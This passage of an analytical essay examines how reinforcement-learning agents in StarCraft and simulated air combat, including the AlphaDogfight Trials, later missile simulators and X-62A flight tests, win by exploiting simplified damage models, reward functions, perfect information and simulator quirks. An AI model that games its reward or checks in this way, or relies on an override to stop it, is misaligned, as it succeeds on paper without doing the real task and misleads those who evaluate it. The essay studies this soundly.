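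Some differences from human play remained. The agent still read lists of units instead of a picture, and it could select its own units anywhere on the map. The cap of 22 actions per five seconds also allowed short bursts. The game advances in steps of 45 milliseconds, so an agent that acted on every step could use all 22 actions in one second.

The paper compares "effective" actions per minute, as counted by the game. Depending on the race, AlphaStar averaged 183 to 211 and humans 165 to 205. The rate exceeded only 0.1% of the time was 487 to 655 for AlphaStar and 671 to 1,259 for humans. These figures only partly address the complaint about peaks, because they combine fighting with building, and Korzekwa's criticism depended on separating the two.

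### Changing the interface and playing again

Vinyals and colleagues also ran experiments that changed one part of the interface at a time. Among agents that had only imitated humans, those with the full view beat the game's "elite" built-in AI in 96% of games, while those with a camera won 87% and so lost about three times as often.

For speed, they trained agents under different limits in a simplified setting, with one map and one race, and compared their Elo ratings.

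| Action limit, relative to the normal one | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 1,392 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 10% | 1,145 |

By the paper's rating formula, an agent with the normal action limit should beat one with no limit in about 59% of games. The researchers had not expected extra speed to make agents worse. They suggest that the faster agents spent their training refining their control of individual fights and learned fewer strategies. Halving the limit barely weakened the agent, so strong play in this setting did not depend on a high action rate.

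The experiment doesn't show why AlphaStar beat MaNa. Its agents learned under their limits and could adapt to them, while the December agents had learned with bursts of fast actions available and may have come to rely on them. To measure that reliance, a tester would keep the December policy unchanged, lower its cap and play many more games against opponents of the same standard. Retraining under the lower cap would instead test whether an opponent needs the speed to win at all. An unchanged policy can also fail simply because a restriction is new to it, as a policy that has never used a camera will play badly with one, however good its strategy.

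The Nature results don't isolate the effect of speed either, because the team changed the view, the action cap, the races, the maps and the length of training at the same time. They do show that a learned opponent can reach Grandmaster level without the advantages critics objected to most.

In his thesis *AlphaStar*, Choi (2020), one of the program's designers, argues that changing how a player interacts with a game changes the game itself. His example is chess, which becomes mostly brute-force search if players have unlimited time, and an exercise in writing fast code if they have a microsecond per move. For the same reason, a combat simulator with perfect physics can still have low fidelity if its agents get information too early, see too much or act too precisely. The sensor model has to cover what an agent knows and how old that information is, and the control model has to cover how often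 and how accurately the agent can act.

The right limits depend on what the opponent represents. Fifty precise orders in five seconds are an artifact if it represents a human commander, but may be realistic if it represents a computer directing a swarm of drones. Limiting it to human speed would then make it too weak. Opponents that represent machines still need limits on their information, because agents in simulated dogfights have had perfect information about the other aircraft, which no onboard computer could rely on having.

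## Head-on gun attacks in the 2020 AlphaDogfight Trials

In August 2020 a reinforcement-learning agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights, mostly by flying straight at the other aircraft and shooting it from the front. Air Force rules forbid that attack in training. The simulated gun made the attack far easier than a real gun would, but the agent's precise aim also impressed the pilots who watched.

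The fights came at the end of the AlphaDogfight Trials, which DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held to find out whether AI agents could learn close-range air combat. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the eight teams ranged from large defence contractors to a four-person firm, and they had less than a year to train their agents. DARPA also hoped to earn the respect of fighter pilots, whose trust it needed for a larger programme called Air Combat Evolution.

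The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator and ran the contest, which *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes from the organisers' side. In the first two trials, in November 2019 and January 2020, the teams fought the laboratory's own agents, which ranged from one that flew straight and level to one that had trained by self-play. In the last trial, on 18–20 August 2020, the teams also fought one another. Heron Systems, a company of about 30 people, beat Lockheed Martin 16–4 in the final. Its agent, Falco, then faced a pilot with the call sign "Banger", who had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had graduated from the Air Force's course for weapons instructors.

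The open-source flight dynamics program JSBSim computed how the simulated F-16s moved. Agents controlled the aircraft through its stick, rudder and throttle, and could not turn harder than a real F-16. Lockheed's team calls the environment "high-fidelity", which is fair for the flying, but the gun was simulated much more crudely.

### A gun without bullets

Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, give the gun model in full. No agent fires anything. Each aircraft starts with a health of 1 and loses health whenever it is inside the other's weapons engagement zone. This zone is a cone that extends from the nose with an aperture of 2°, or 1° to either side, and covers distances from 500 to 3,000 feet. At a distance of d feet, the target loses health at a rate per second of

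D(d) = (3000 − d) / 2500, for 500 ≤ d ≤ 3000,

and loses nothing at other distances. An aircraft loses the fight when its health reaches zero or when it drops below 1,000 feet, the "hard deck" that stands in for the ground. After 300 seconds the fight is a draw.

The damage rate rises from zero at 3,000 feet to 1 at 500 feet, then drops immediately to zero at closer range. The formula has no term for the direction of the attack, so a second on target from the front does as much damage as a second from behind at the same distance.

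Suppose two aircraft fly straight at each other and one keeps its nose perfectly on target. If the distance shrinks at v feet per second, the aircraft spend 1/v seconds on each foot. The damage from the whole pass is therefore

(1/v) ∫ (3000 − d)/2500 dd, from d = 500 to d = 3000, which equals 1250/v.

Two aircraft flying toward each other at 500 knots each close at about 1,690 feet per second. At that speed, a pass through the gun zone takes 1.5 seconds and removes 0.74 of the target's health, so two passes destroy it.

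| Perfectly aimed shot | Seconds on target | Health removed |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on, 500 knots each | 1.5 | 0.74 |
| Head-on, 500 knots each, breaking off at 800 feet | 1.3 | 0.57 |
| Head-on, 370 knots each | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| From behind, holding 1,500 feet | 1.7 | 1.00 |
| From behind, holding 2,500 feet | 5.0 | 1.00 |

A steady shot from 1,500 feet behind an opponent does 0.6 damage per second and kills in 1.7 seconds, while a head-on pass averages 0.5 damage per second. To get behind its opponent, an aircraft has to win a turning fight, which pilots spend years learning to do. From neutral positions, it can take a head-on shot almost at once, and at slower speeds a single pass is enough to kill.

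Half the damage of a head-on pass comes after the aircraft are within about 1,230 feet of each other, which is the last 0.4 seconds if each is flying at 500 knots. An agent that turns away early to avoid a collision gives up the most valuable part of the attack.

### What the model leaves out

Real shells leave a fighter's cannon at roughly 3,400 feet per second, so in a head-on pass, a shell fired from 3,000 feet takes about 0.6 seconds to reach the target, ignoring air resistance. In that time, a target pulling 9 g (nine times the acceleration of gravity) moves about 50 feet off its original path. Agents in the Trials only had to point at the target's current position, without allowing for this movement as a real gunner must.

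Shells also scatter, and the chance of a hit depends on how large the target looks from the gun. The model roughly accounts for distance by lowering the damage rate as range increases, but it applies the same rate to a thin nose-on silhouette as to a broad view of the wings. An aircraft with a tenth of its health left flies and aims as well as an intact one. The fight stops the moment one side reaches zero, although in reality the loser's last shells would still be in the air.

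The simulator also gave each agent the other aircraft's exact position, speed, attitude and rate of rotation, wherever that aircraft was. This mattered because the gun zone is narrow. One degree to the side is 52 feet at a distance of 3,000 feet but only 9 feet at 500, so an error of a few feet in the target's position could spoil the shot at close range, where it does the most damage.

Finally, the agents had no incentive to avoid a collision, because the rules that Pope and colleagues describe include no penalty for hitting the other aircraft or its wreckage. The Center for Public Integrity reported that Heron's agent sometimes came within 100 feet of a mid-air crash before veering away. It added that a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris and lose an engine. At a closing speed of 1,690 feet per second, an attacker who makes the kill at 500 feet reaches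 the wreck 0.3 seconds later.

### Rewards that ignored direction

Lockheed's agent, PHANG-MAN, consisted of three policies and a selector that chose among them ten times a second. The team trained each policy separately with its own reward. The "control zone" policy earned reward for getting behind the opponent and staying there, which is what fighter pilots had advised. The other two, an aggressive and a conservative "shooter", replaced that part of the reward with a simpler one,

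r = −(θ/180)^(4/9),

where θ is the angle in degrees between the agent's nose and the opponent. The penalty disappears when the agent points straight at its target, and the target's own heading makes no difference. The shooters also earned reward for holding the target in the gun zone and lost reward when they were in the opponent's. Because none of this favoured an attack from behind, they learned to attack from all sides, including head-on.

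To further encourage shooting, the team started every training fight for the shooters with one aircraft in the other's gun zone and gave both aircraft ten times their normal health, because otherwise some fights ended within a single time step.

The shooters' rewards ignored direction, so they matched the contest's scoring more closely than the pilots' advice did. The advice was still useful, because the control zone policy did better than the aggressive shooter from neutral positions, where manoeuvring mattered more. The aggressive shooter did better when fights began nose to nose.

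Pope and colleagues also found that tiny numerical differences could change the outcome of a fight. When they ran the same networks with the same inputs on two types of graphics processor, the outputs differed by about 10⁻⁶, probably because the chips rounded numbers differently. The agent acted 50 times a second, so the differences built up and the aircraft drifted onto another path, which sometimes turned a win into a loss. If a difference doubled every second, for example, it would grow about a millionfold in 20 seconds. The team cut the inputs to six decimal places and the actions to two so that the agent would behave the same on any machine.

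Because of this sensitivity, one fight is weak evidence about which side is better. The sensitivity does not show that the agent was exploiting an error, since small differences can also decide a real dogfight. Real sensors would introduce errors far larger than a rounding difference, and cutting off decimals does not prepare a policy for them.

### How Heron won the final

Heron trained its agent for about five weeks against a league of 102 other agents, which had different rewards, network designs and ways of controlling the aircraft. Ben Bell, who led the work, said this variety made the agent robust against any opponent, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*. The company counted at least four billion training examples.

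Bell also credited smooth control. Heron's policy acted about ten times a second, while most rivals seemed to act 50 times. When both aircraft fly at 500 knots, a pass through the gun zone allows about 15 actions at the slower rate and 74 at the faster one. In a live YouTube question session reported by Aviation Today (2020), Bell explained that with so few corrections available, the agent had to line up early on a path that would keep its opponent in the cone for the next three seconds.

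Heron's agent changed its controls every tenth of a second, which does not fit the claim in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* that the AI gained an advantage from adjustments on a "nanosecond level". As with the StarCraft agents that did worse without a speed limit, acting faster was not obviously better, though nobody reported testing Heron's agent at both rates. Lockheed instead raised the rate of its control zone policy from 10 actions a second to 50.

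Bell and the Lockheed team explain the final differently. Bell said that both aircraft would point at each other and do damage, and that Heron won in the fractions of a second when the nose of Lockheed's aircraft slipped out of line. But Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed's agent scored 7% more shots than Heron's and lost because its shots came from further away and each did less damage. Inside about 800 feet, Lockheed's agent broke off to prepare for the next pass, while Heron's kept coming.

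Under the gun formula, an aircraft that broke off first lost more health than its opponent. Suppose both agents aim perfectly at 500 knots each, and only one breaks off at 800 feet. After the first pass, the one that broke off has 0.26 of its health left and the other has 0.43. On the second pass they damage each other equally until the one that broke off dies, which leaves the winner with about 0.17. This fits Pope and colleagues' description of fights in which Lockheed's agent died in the opening exchange and Heron's survived with little health. When Lockheed's agent survived that exchange, it generally gained the better position and kept it.

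Pope and colleagues suspect that their agent broke off because it had trained with ten times the normal health, which made position worth more than immediate damage. Their published reward function suggests another cause. The reward for shots was at its full value at middle distances but fell to half at 1,000 feet and to about 2% at 800, even though the contest's damage rate kept rising as the distance shrank to 500 feet. At 800 feet, the penalty for being in the opponent's sights was still near its full value, so an agent trained on this reward would do better by turning away.

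Lockheed's reward therefore discouraged the riskiest part of a head-on attack, and the agent did worse in the simulator for avoiding it. In a real fight, with live guns and a risk of collision, breaking off at 800 feet would still be dangerously late. Pope and colleagues argue that their agent might make a better wingman where self-preservation matters and head-on attacks are not feasible.

### The fights against human pilots

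Banger flew from a chair with replica controls and a virtual-reality headset. The display showed where the opponent was when it was out of view, and flashed red when he was being hit. He began with standard F-16 tactics and lost the first four fights quickly. According to Pressman (2020), he tried to dodge when the agent flew straight at him, but it twisted round behind him more easily than a human pilot could.

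In the fifth fight Banger turned sharply away to avoid the early head-on shots, then took the fight down towards the hard deck, the minimum altitude. This was sensible because Heron's agents had flown below it in almost half of their defensive situations in earlier trials, but Heron had since trained its agent to stay above it. The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020) describes how the agent at first could not get its nose low enough to shoot, then got onto Banger's tail and made the kill from just inside 3,000 feet.

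A Navy squadron commander who flies the F/A-18 counted the shots for The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*. Over the five fights, the agent took 15 valid gun shots and the human pilot, Banger, took none. This count is more informative than the 5–0 score, because an agent that won only 55% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of winning all five fights if each were independent.

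Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of the weapons instructor course 5–0, with aggressive shots from the front and side. Two teams with different designs had arrived at the same kind of attack, which suggests that the attack suited the simulator and was not just a product of Heron's training. Lockheed's agent tended to break off at 800 feet, so the result also suggests that an agent could beat a skilled human without pressing the attack to the end.

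### Why pilots do not practise the shot

Pilots measure the direction of an attack by its aspect angle, which is 0° from directly behind the target and 180° from directly in front. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2020) set out the training rules in force at the time of the Trials. Fighters normally had to stay at least 500 feet apart, and an attacker had to stop any gun attack from an aspect of more than 135° once within 9,000 feet. The simulated gun reached only 3,000 feet, so the second rule prohibited every head-on shot that could score. The U.S. Air Force's *AFMAN11-214* (2022), which replaced these rules, kept both limits. The U.S. Navy's *T-45A UJPT, ADV, & IUT ACMFP-01*, a guide for student pilots, requires the same 500-foot separation and prohibits head-on gun attacks altogether.

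The separation rule would almost prevent the attack by itself. Suppose two aircraft are on a collision course at 500 knots each, and one of them could pull 9 g instantly. It would have to start turning about 3,100 feet away to miss the other by 500 feet, before the target entered the gun zone. If both waited until they were 500 feet apart and then pulled in opposite directions, they would miss by about 25 feet, less than the wingspan of an F-16.

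These rules prevent accidents and would not bind a pilot in war, but they still shape how pilots fight because pilots fall back on what they have practised. Aviation Week quoted Banger as saying that he might not be comfortable flying where he could hit something or taking a high-aspect shot, and that the AI would exploit this.

The rules do not fully explain the result, however. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed the programme for DARPA, said that both aircraft had routinely broken the 500-foot and 135° limits. Banger therefore broke the same limits as his opponent but still never got a valid shot.

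### What pilots and officials made of it

Javorsek, a former F-16 pilot, was among the more cautious. He said after the match that the AI might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" that nobody had considered, and that there had been "some peculiar behaviors" in the fights. He did not name an artifact. The gun model is an obvious candidate, but it was hardly hidden, since the organisers had written it, every team trained on it, and Javorsek later co-authored the Lockheed paper that printed the formula. Those involved may not have foreseen how strongly it would favour attacks from the front.

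The Navy commander wrote that a head-on gun attack would be a "low probability shot" even without the training ban, because a pilot has about three seconds to track the target, judge the firing solution and fire while avoiding a collision. He was impressed that Heron's agent could fine-tune its aim in that time, and he expected that an AI with the same data he had in the cockpit could take a valid missile shot faster than he could. He stressed that perfect information was a large advantage and that supplying comparable data in a real aircraft would take considerable work.

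Banger was the most favourable to head-on gun attacks. He said that in combat against a single enemy, he "would love to have it take that high-aspect gunshot", where "it" was an autonomous aircraft flying on his side. A collision that kills a pilot might be an acceptable exchange when the attacker is uncrewed and costs less than its target.

Fighter pilots had told researchers at the Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI), whose team came sixth, that the key to a dogfight was to get behind the opponent and stay there. According to GTRI (2020), Eric Squires, one of the team's leaders, saw Heron's head-on shots as a sign of how much the AI had learned on its own, but he acknowledged that the simulation differed from live flight.

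Bell defended Heron's tactic in Sandboxx News' *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*, saying that a manoeuvre can be effective even if it scares human pilots. He said the agent gave equal weight to damaging its opponent and avoiding damage, so it would take a 51% chance of a kill when approaching a head-on pass. Heron could make the agent more careful by changing those weights.

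This willingness to gamble comes from the reward, not the simulated gun, so a better simulator would not remove it. Few air forces would take the same risk if it meant losing nearly one aircraft and pilot for every enemy shot down.

### Separating the gun from the aim

Everyone in the contest had the same gun, so it cannot by itself explain why Heron won. But the gun model made head-on aim the skill that mattered, because it let an agent do most of the damage needed for a kill in the first seconds of a fight, when the aircraft rush towards each other. An agent that could hold its nose within one degree of the target during those seconds would usually win before any turning fight began.

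If shells spread out evenly with distance, damage would fall with the square of the distance. With the damage rate kept at 1 per second at 500 feet, a perfect head-on pass with both aircraft at 500 knots would remove about 0.25 of the target's health instead of 0.74, and four passes would not quite be enough for a kill. The shot from behind would also be weaker, needing nine seconds for a kill at 1,500 feet. More realistic scatter would therefore end the quick head-on kills and force the agent to survive several near-collisions, but it would not make the head-on attack worthless compared with other shots. Leaving out the danger of collision, debris and return fire probably helped the tactic more than leaving out scatter did.

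Precise control explains more of the win over Banger than of the win over Lockheed. Banger had the same gun and the same opportunities but could not hold the cone on target at all. The Lockheed agent could hold it there, and lost largely because it did not fly as close. Flying in a way that would be suicidal in a real aircraft probably mattered more in the Lockheed match than steadier aim.

The fifth fight is the best evidence that Heron's agent could do more than win head-on passes, because Banger survived the opening and still lost to an attack from behind. However, it is only one fight. The simulator also favoured Banger in one respect, because he could pull up to 9 g without the physical strain that would have worn him down, but not affected the agent, in a real aircraft.

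This evidence does not show how much of the agent's success came from its aim and how much from its information. Holding a target within one degree is much easier for a policy that receives the target's exact position and rate of rotation. Testers could keep Heron's policy unchanged and rerun the fights with noise in the opponent's position, then rerun them without the noise but with no damage from aspects above 135°. Far fewer wins with the noise would suggest that Heron relied on perfect information, and far fewer without the head-on damage would suggest that it relied on the head-on shot. DeMay and colleagues acknowledge that the winning agents had unrealistic advantages such as perfect information, but they describe no such reruns.

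The head-on attack, as the agent flew it, fits the definition of an exploit reasonably well, since it would probably work much less well with real shells, uncertain sensors and a risk of collision. The idea may still be sound. An uncrewed aircraft that can aim during a head-on pass could use an attack that human pilots have trained themselves to avoid, and an enemy might build such an aircraft.

General James Holmes, then head of the Air Force's Air Combat Command, wanted to try such AI first in aggressor squadrons, the units that play the enemy in training, according to Aviation Today. Human pilots who trained against Heron's agent in this simulator would learn to turn hard away from a head-on pass, as Banger did in his last fight. That would be useful practice if future enemies could make the shot, but otherwise it would teach pilots to give up a good position to avoid a gun that would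 probably miss.

In live training, the agent would also have to obey the limits on separation and aspect, which would rule out its most successful attack. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) notes that DARPA's programme later put agents into a modified F-16. But a policy that had learned to win in the first head-on pass would first have to learn another way to fight.

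## Later air-combat agents: missile models and flight tests

Since the AlphaDogfight Trials, DARPA and several research groups have moved from gun combat to long-range missile combat. In combat beyond visual range, the aircraft may start up to 100 kilometres apart and find each other by radar. A missile can take minutes to arrive, while both sides keep manoeuvring. The simulator has to predict whether it will hit, and a learned opponent can exploit any error in that prediction. Developers have also begun to fly learned agents in real fighter aircraft. These flights expose errors in how the simulated aircraft moves, but much less about the simulated weapons.

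### Three ways to model a missile

The crudest missile model uses a fixed kill probability. If the target is within a set range when an aircraft fires, the missile has, say, a 50% chance of destroying it. Nothing either aircraft does afterwards changes the result. This model rewards an agent for firing from the greatest permitted distance and leaving at once.

A launch-zone table accounts for more of the situation. Engineers calculate in advance how far the missile can reach for many combinations of altitude, speed and direction, and the simulator looks up the matching entry when an aircraft fires. Each entry assumes the target will behave in a certain way, such as flying straight on. An attacker could therefore win by meeting the table's conditions for only an instant, for example by climbing briefly just before firing. A defender could turn away at the moment of launch, so that the simulator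 counts the shot as out of range, and then turn straight back. A real missile would still be in the air and might hit it.

A fly-out model computes the missile's flight step by step from the motor's thrust, air drag, the guidance law that steers the missile, and the seeker, a sensor in the nose that finds the target near the end of the flight. Running away and diving now work for roughly the same reasons as in reality, but a learned opponent can still exploit finer details. A defender that meets the same guidance law millions of times may learn a rhythm of turns that slows that missile but no other. If the simulated seeker loses any target approaching below an exact speed, the defender can learn to stay just under that speed. Real pilots also try to hide from radar by flying at right angles to it, but they do not know an enemy radar's limits so precisely.

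A long time step can also let a simulated missile pass through its target without registering a hit. If the simulator checks for hits only every 0.4 seconds, a missile closing at 1,500 metres per second covers 600 metres between checks.

### Why a shot from maximum range can look best

Suppose two aircraft fly toward each other, each at 300 metres per second. The simulator gives any missile fired from within 64 kilometres a 50% chance of a kill, and an agent scores +1 for killing its opponent and −1 for dying. This example leaves out any missile the opponent fires at the start, since it would threaten the agent either way.

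If the agent fires at 64 kilometres and turns away, it scores 0.5 on average. It could instead close to 19 kilometres before firing, which takes 75 seconds. If q is the chance that the opponent kills it on the way in, its average score is

(1 − q) × 0.5 − q = 0.5 − 1.5q.

This value is never more than 0.5, so the agent cannot gain by going closer, whatever the opponent does. Turning away after the shot does not disadvantage the agent, because the simulator has already determined whether the missile hits.

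Now let the missile lose energy. Once its motor burns out, drag slows it in proportion to the density of the air and the square of its speed. With constant air density and no gravity, its speed after a distance x is

V = V₀e^(−x/L),

where V₀ is its speed at burnout and L is a length that depends on the missile's mass and shape and on the air density. Take V₀ as 1,200 metres per second, about four times the speed of sound at high altitude, and L as 30 kilometres. Assume that the missile starts at full speed and can no longer hit once it has slowed to the target's 300 metres per second. That happens after 75 seconds, when it has flown 41.6 kilometres.

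The target covers 22.5 kilometres in the same time. If it keeps flying toward the attacker, the missile can hit it from 41.6 + 22.5, or about 64 kilometres. If it turns and flies directly away at launch, the attacker must fire from within 41.6 − 22.5, or about 19 kilometres.

| Missile model | Average score for firing at 64 km and turning away | Average score for closing to 19 km first |
|---|---|---|
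| Fixed 50% chance within 64 km | 0.5 | 0.5 − 1.5q |
| Energy loss, against a target that runs at launch | 0 | 0.5 − 1.5q |

With energy loss, going closer is better whenever q is below one third. The best tactic therefore depends on how dangerous the opponent is, as it would in a real fight. An agent trained with the fixed probability would fire all its missiles at 64 kilometres and miss an alert opponent every time.

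The example leaves out some reasons to fire early, such as that a distant shot may force the opponent to turn away and give up its own attack. It also leaves out the risk that a shooter's missile may miss if the shooter turns away too soon, because many long-range missiles need updates from the launching aircraft's radar until their own seekers take over.

### What recent simulators simplify

*BVR Gym* (Scukins, Klein and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source simulator from the Swedish aircraft maker Saab and the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. It combines the flight dynamics program that the AlphaDogfight Trials used with a model of a missile's flight after launch. Because the performance of real missiles is secret, the researchers relied on public estimates, citing Wikipedia's article on the American AIM-120. The simulated missile accelerates to four times the speed of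 sound, climbs into thinner air and then steers by proportional navigation, turning in proportion to how fast the direction to its target is changing.

In one task, an agent had to evade a missile fired from 40 to 80 kilometres away. It knew where the missile had been launched but not where it was now. This is realistic, because something so small is hard for a fighter's radar to detect at that distance. The agent learned to dive and fly away from the launch point, as pilots do in training. This works because drag is proportional to air density. Air at an altitude of 3 kilometres is about 2.2 times as dense as air at 10 kilometres, so a missile that follows its target down loses the same amount of speed in less than half the distance.

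The tactic is sound, but its timing depends on the missile data. If the real missile holds its speed better than the public estimates suggest, an agent that has learned to turn away at the last safe moment will turn too late. A fault in the reward, separate from any error in the missile model, could also distort the behaviour. The reward equalled the distance by which the missile missed, so a miss of ten kilometres scored ten times as much as a miss of one. An agent could therefore score well by fleeing much further than necessary, when a pilot would want to return to the fight.

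Scukins and colleagues made more simplifications in a second task, a duel between two aircraft with two missiles each. The agent always knew the enemy's exact position, made a decision only once every ten seconds and started from the same place each time. The simulator fired the agent's missiles automatically when the launch conditions were right. The enemy followed a hand-written script. After training, the agent won more fights than it lost. As it got better at dodging the enemy's first missile, the enemy used its second more often.

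This shows that the agent learned to survive the first shot. It could also have learned exactly when the scripted enemy fires and lured it into wasting missiles from too far away, but the researchers do not report that it did. With a fixed start and script, an agent could win by memorising a series of turns, as policies did in the first StarCraft benchmark.

*BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026), a newer open-source simulator, models the missile in more detail. It includes the fuel that the missile burns, the change in drag with speed and a limit on how hard the missile can turn. It computes the missile's flight with a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which is far more accurate than the Euler method that gave Sims's swimming creatures free energy. It also divides the 0.4-second interval between decisions into smaller physics steps.

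One of Sun and Tan's tests shows how much the guidance law matters. They fired a simulated AIM-120 at an F-16 flying straight, 30 kilometres away. With proportional navigation, the missile took 36 seconds to hit and arrived at 1.35 times the speed of sound. With a guidance law that first climbs and then adjusts its steering in stages, it took 28 seconds and arrived at 1.71 times the speed of sound, with about 60% more kinetic energy. An agent that had learned to outrun the slower missile might not survive the faster one. Sun and Tan no longer had the original flight data and treat this single case as a rough check.

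The paper describes its radar and missile figures as simplified and its treatment of electronic warfare, weather, terrain and countermeasures as incomplete. The policy chooses a heading, an altitude, a speed and whether to fire. The simulator selects the target and the weapon, so the policy never has to decide which of several enemies to shoot during training.

Sun and Tan also trained a policy on the F-16 alone and then tested it in four other aircraft without further training. It won 45.5% of its fights when each aircraft had its own low-level controller, the software that turns commands such as "climb" into movements of the control surfaces. When every aircraft used the F-16's controller, it won 13.2%. In the F-22, its win rate fell from 80% to zero. Changing software that the policy does not observe can therefore decide nearly every fight. The missiles and radars came from the same simulator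 throughout, so this test could not show whether the policy relied on errors in them.

*Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation* (Jung, Son and colleagues, 2026) simulates closer fights, in which an F-16 agent has a gun, five short-range missiles and five countermeasures. The agent can fire a missile only when the target is within set limits of distance and angle. It must then keep the target locked for the missile to work, so it can't fire and leave. The gun follows the engagement zone from Lockheed's AlphaDogfight paper, so researchers were still using the 2020 gun model in 2026.

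The countermeasures work within a circle whose size depends on the missile's. If an agent tries to use one outside that circle, the simulator ignores the request without using one up. An agent could therefore request a countermeasure at every step, and the simulator would release it at the first moment it could work. A real pilot who released decoys too early would lose them. Jung and colleagues show an agent that defeats a missile and then shoots back, but do not report whether it used repeated requests to get the timing right. They acknowledge that their model treats weapons mainly as a limited supply, without lasting physical consequences.

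The word "realistic" may describe only one part of a simulator. In *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) trained agents in their own simulator, then connected them to VR-Forces, a program that defence organisations use for tactical exercises, so that people could fight with or against them. In simulated evaluation, the agents won 80% of ten-against-ten battles. The paper describes a detailed model of F-16 flight but no missile or radar model.

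Their connection works in two ways. Either the original simulator still computes how the agents' aircraft move and sends the results to VR-Forces, or the agents send their actions to VR-Forces and it computes the movement. The second way comes close to a transfer test, but only of flying. Selmonaj and colleagues give no win rates for either. They also plan to train agents in VR-Forces, which would then no longer be an independent check on those agents.

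None of these four papers reports that an agent exploited a fault in its missiles, radar or countermeasures, or describes a search for such exploits.

### DARPA's programme for models with uncertainty

In November 2022 DARPA invited proposals for Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), which aims to develop agents for fights between groups of aircraft beyond visual range. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA calling for AI reinforcements to bolster US air combat capability* (2022), DARPA wanted new simulation methods as well as new agents. Trimble's *DARPA Moves Autonomous Air Combat To Beyond Visual Range* describes AIR as a $70 million programme.

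On its *AIR* page, DARPA sets a goal of fast, accurate models that "capture uncertainty and automatically improve with more data". The models should also cover incomplete knowledge of both sides and the effects of deception. DARPA says earlier research avoided these problems. Where an ordinary missile model might predict a 60% chance of a hit, one that captures uncertainty might predict 60%, give or take 20 percentage points, because engineers have little data on that kind of shot.

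Developers could use the second number to keep an agent away from tactics that look good only because the model is inaccurate. Suppose the agent must choose between that shot and a closer one with a predicted 50% chance of hitting, give or take 5 points. If training subtracts the uncertainty from each prediction, the distant shot scores 40% and the closer one 45%, so the agent prefers the closer one. DARPA does not explain publicly how AIR's agents use uncertainty during training. Subtracting uncertainty also doesn't help when a wrong prediction has low uncertainty, which could happen if a programming error makes every distant missile hit.

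Contractors have worked on making the models match real equipment. Shephard's *Lockheed Martin to work with DARPA on AI effort* reports a $4.6 million contract for Lockheed to make the government's existing models faster and more accurate at predicting how military systems perform. BAE Systems received a $4 million contract to use machine learning to model sensors, electronic warfare systems and weapons, according to Design Development Today's *BAE Systems lands $4M DARPA contract for tactical autonomy program*.

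AIR had reached flight testing by 16 July 2026, when DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The aircraft is one of several that the Air Force and DARPA have modified under the VENOM project. A pilot on board can switch between human and AI control, and the modification leaves the aircraft's core software unchanged. AIR will use these aircraft to test several agents. Its new manager, Patrick Highland, told Shephard that AIR plans to move from single aircraft to groups (*AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US*).

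James Valpiani, the outgoing manager, said in DARPA's announcement that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it. The announcement includes no figures on how closely AIR's models predict the behavior of real sensors or weapons, or on how often the models' uncertainty estimates are right.

### From simulation to the X-62A

The VENOM flights followed several years of tests in a single aircraft, the X-62A, an F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School has modified so that software can fly it and make it handle like other aircraft. It became the main test aircraft for Air Combat Evolution, the DARPA programme that the AlphaDogfight Trials had prepared for.

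Learned agents flew the VISTA X-62 over California in 12 tests between 1 and 16 December 2022, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. DARPA's agents flew dogfights, while those from an Air Force Research Laboratory project fought beyond visual range. All the opponents were simulated. Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023) mentions more than 17 hours of flight under AI control, apparently in the same tests.

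An official from the laboratory's project said it was critical to fly the agents "to validate the difference from the simulator to live flights", and that engineers could change an agent in response to flight data and fly it again within hours. Another official said the data also improved the simulated models of the aircraft. The Air Force did not publish how large the differences were or which manoeuvres caused them.

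In 2023 the X-62A flew against F-16s in the first dogfights between an AI-controlled aircraft and human-piloted ones. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, which may include some from December 2022. With so many changes, the flights tested a series of different systems, so even a complete list of wins and losses would not give the win rate of any one agent.

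The team increased the danger gradually. The agents first flew defensive manoeuvres, then attacks, and finally nose-to-nose encounters in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined speed, they were 1.1 seconds from meeting. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the AI at any time but never had to during the dogfights. The X-62A also has an automatic safety system that hands back control, and in the December tests the agents had to stay inside their airspace.

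These limits would have weakened the attack that won the 2020 contest. Under that contest's gun model, a perfectly aimed head-on pass at this speed removes 71% of the target's health if the attacker continues to 500 feet, but only 11% if it breaks off at 2,000. Kohler does not report whether 2,000 feet was a set limit or the closest the aircraft came, or how the team applied the rules of practice combat. Developers could build such rules into the reward, so that the agent learns to obey them, or into separate software that overrides the agent. An agent trained with an override may learn to fly up to the limit and rely on the override to keep it from crossing, much as the StarCraft agents relied on the built-in AI to fight for them.

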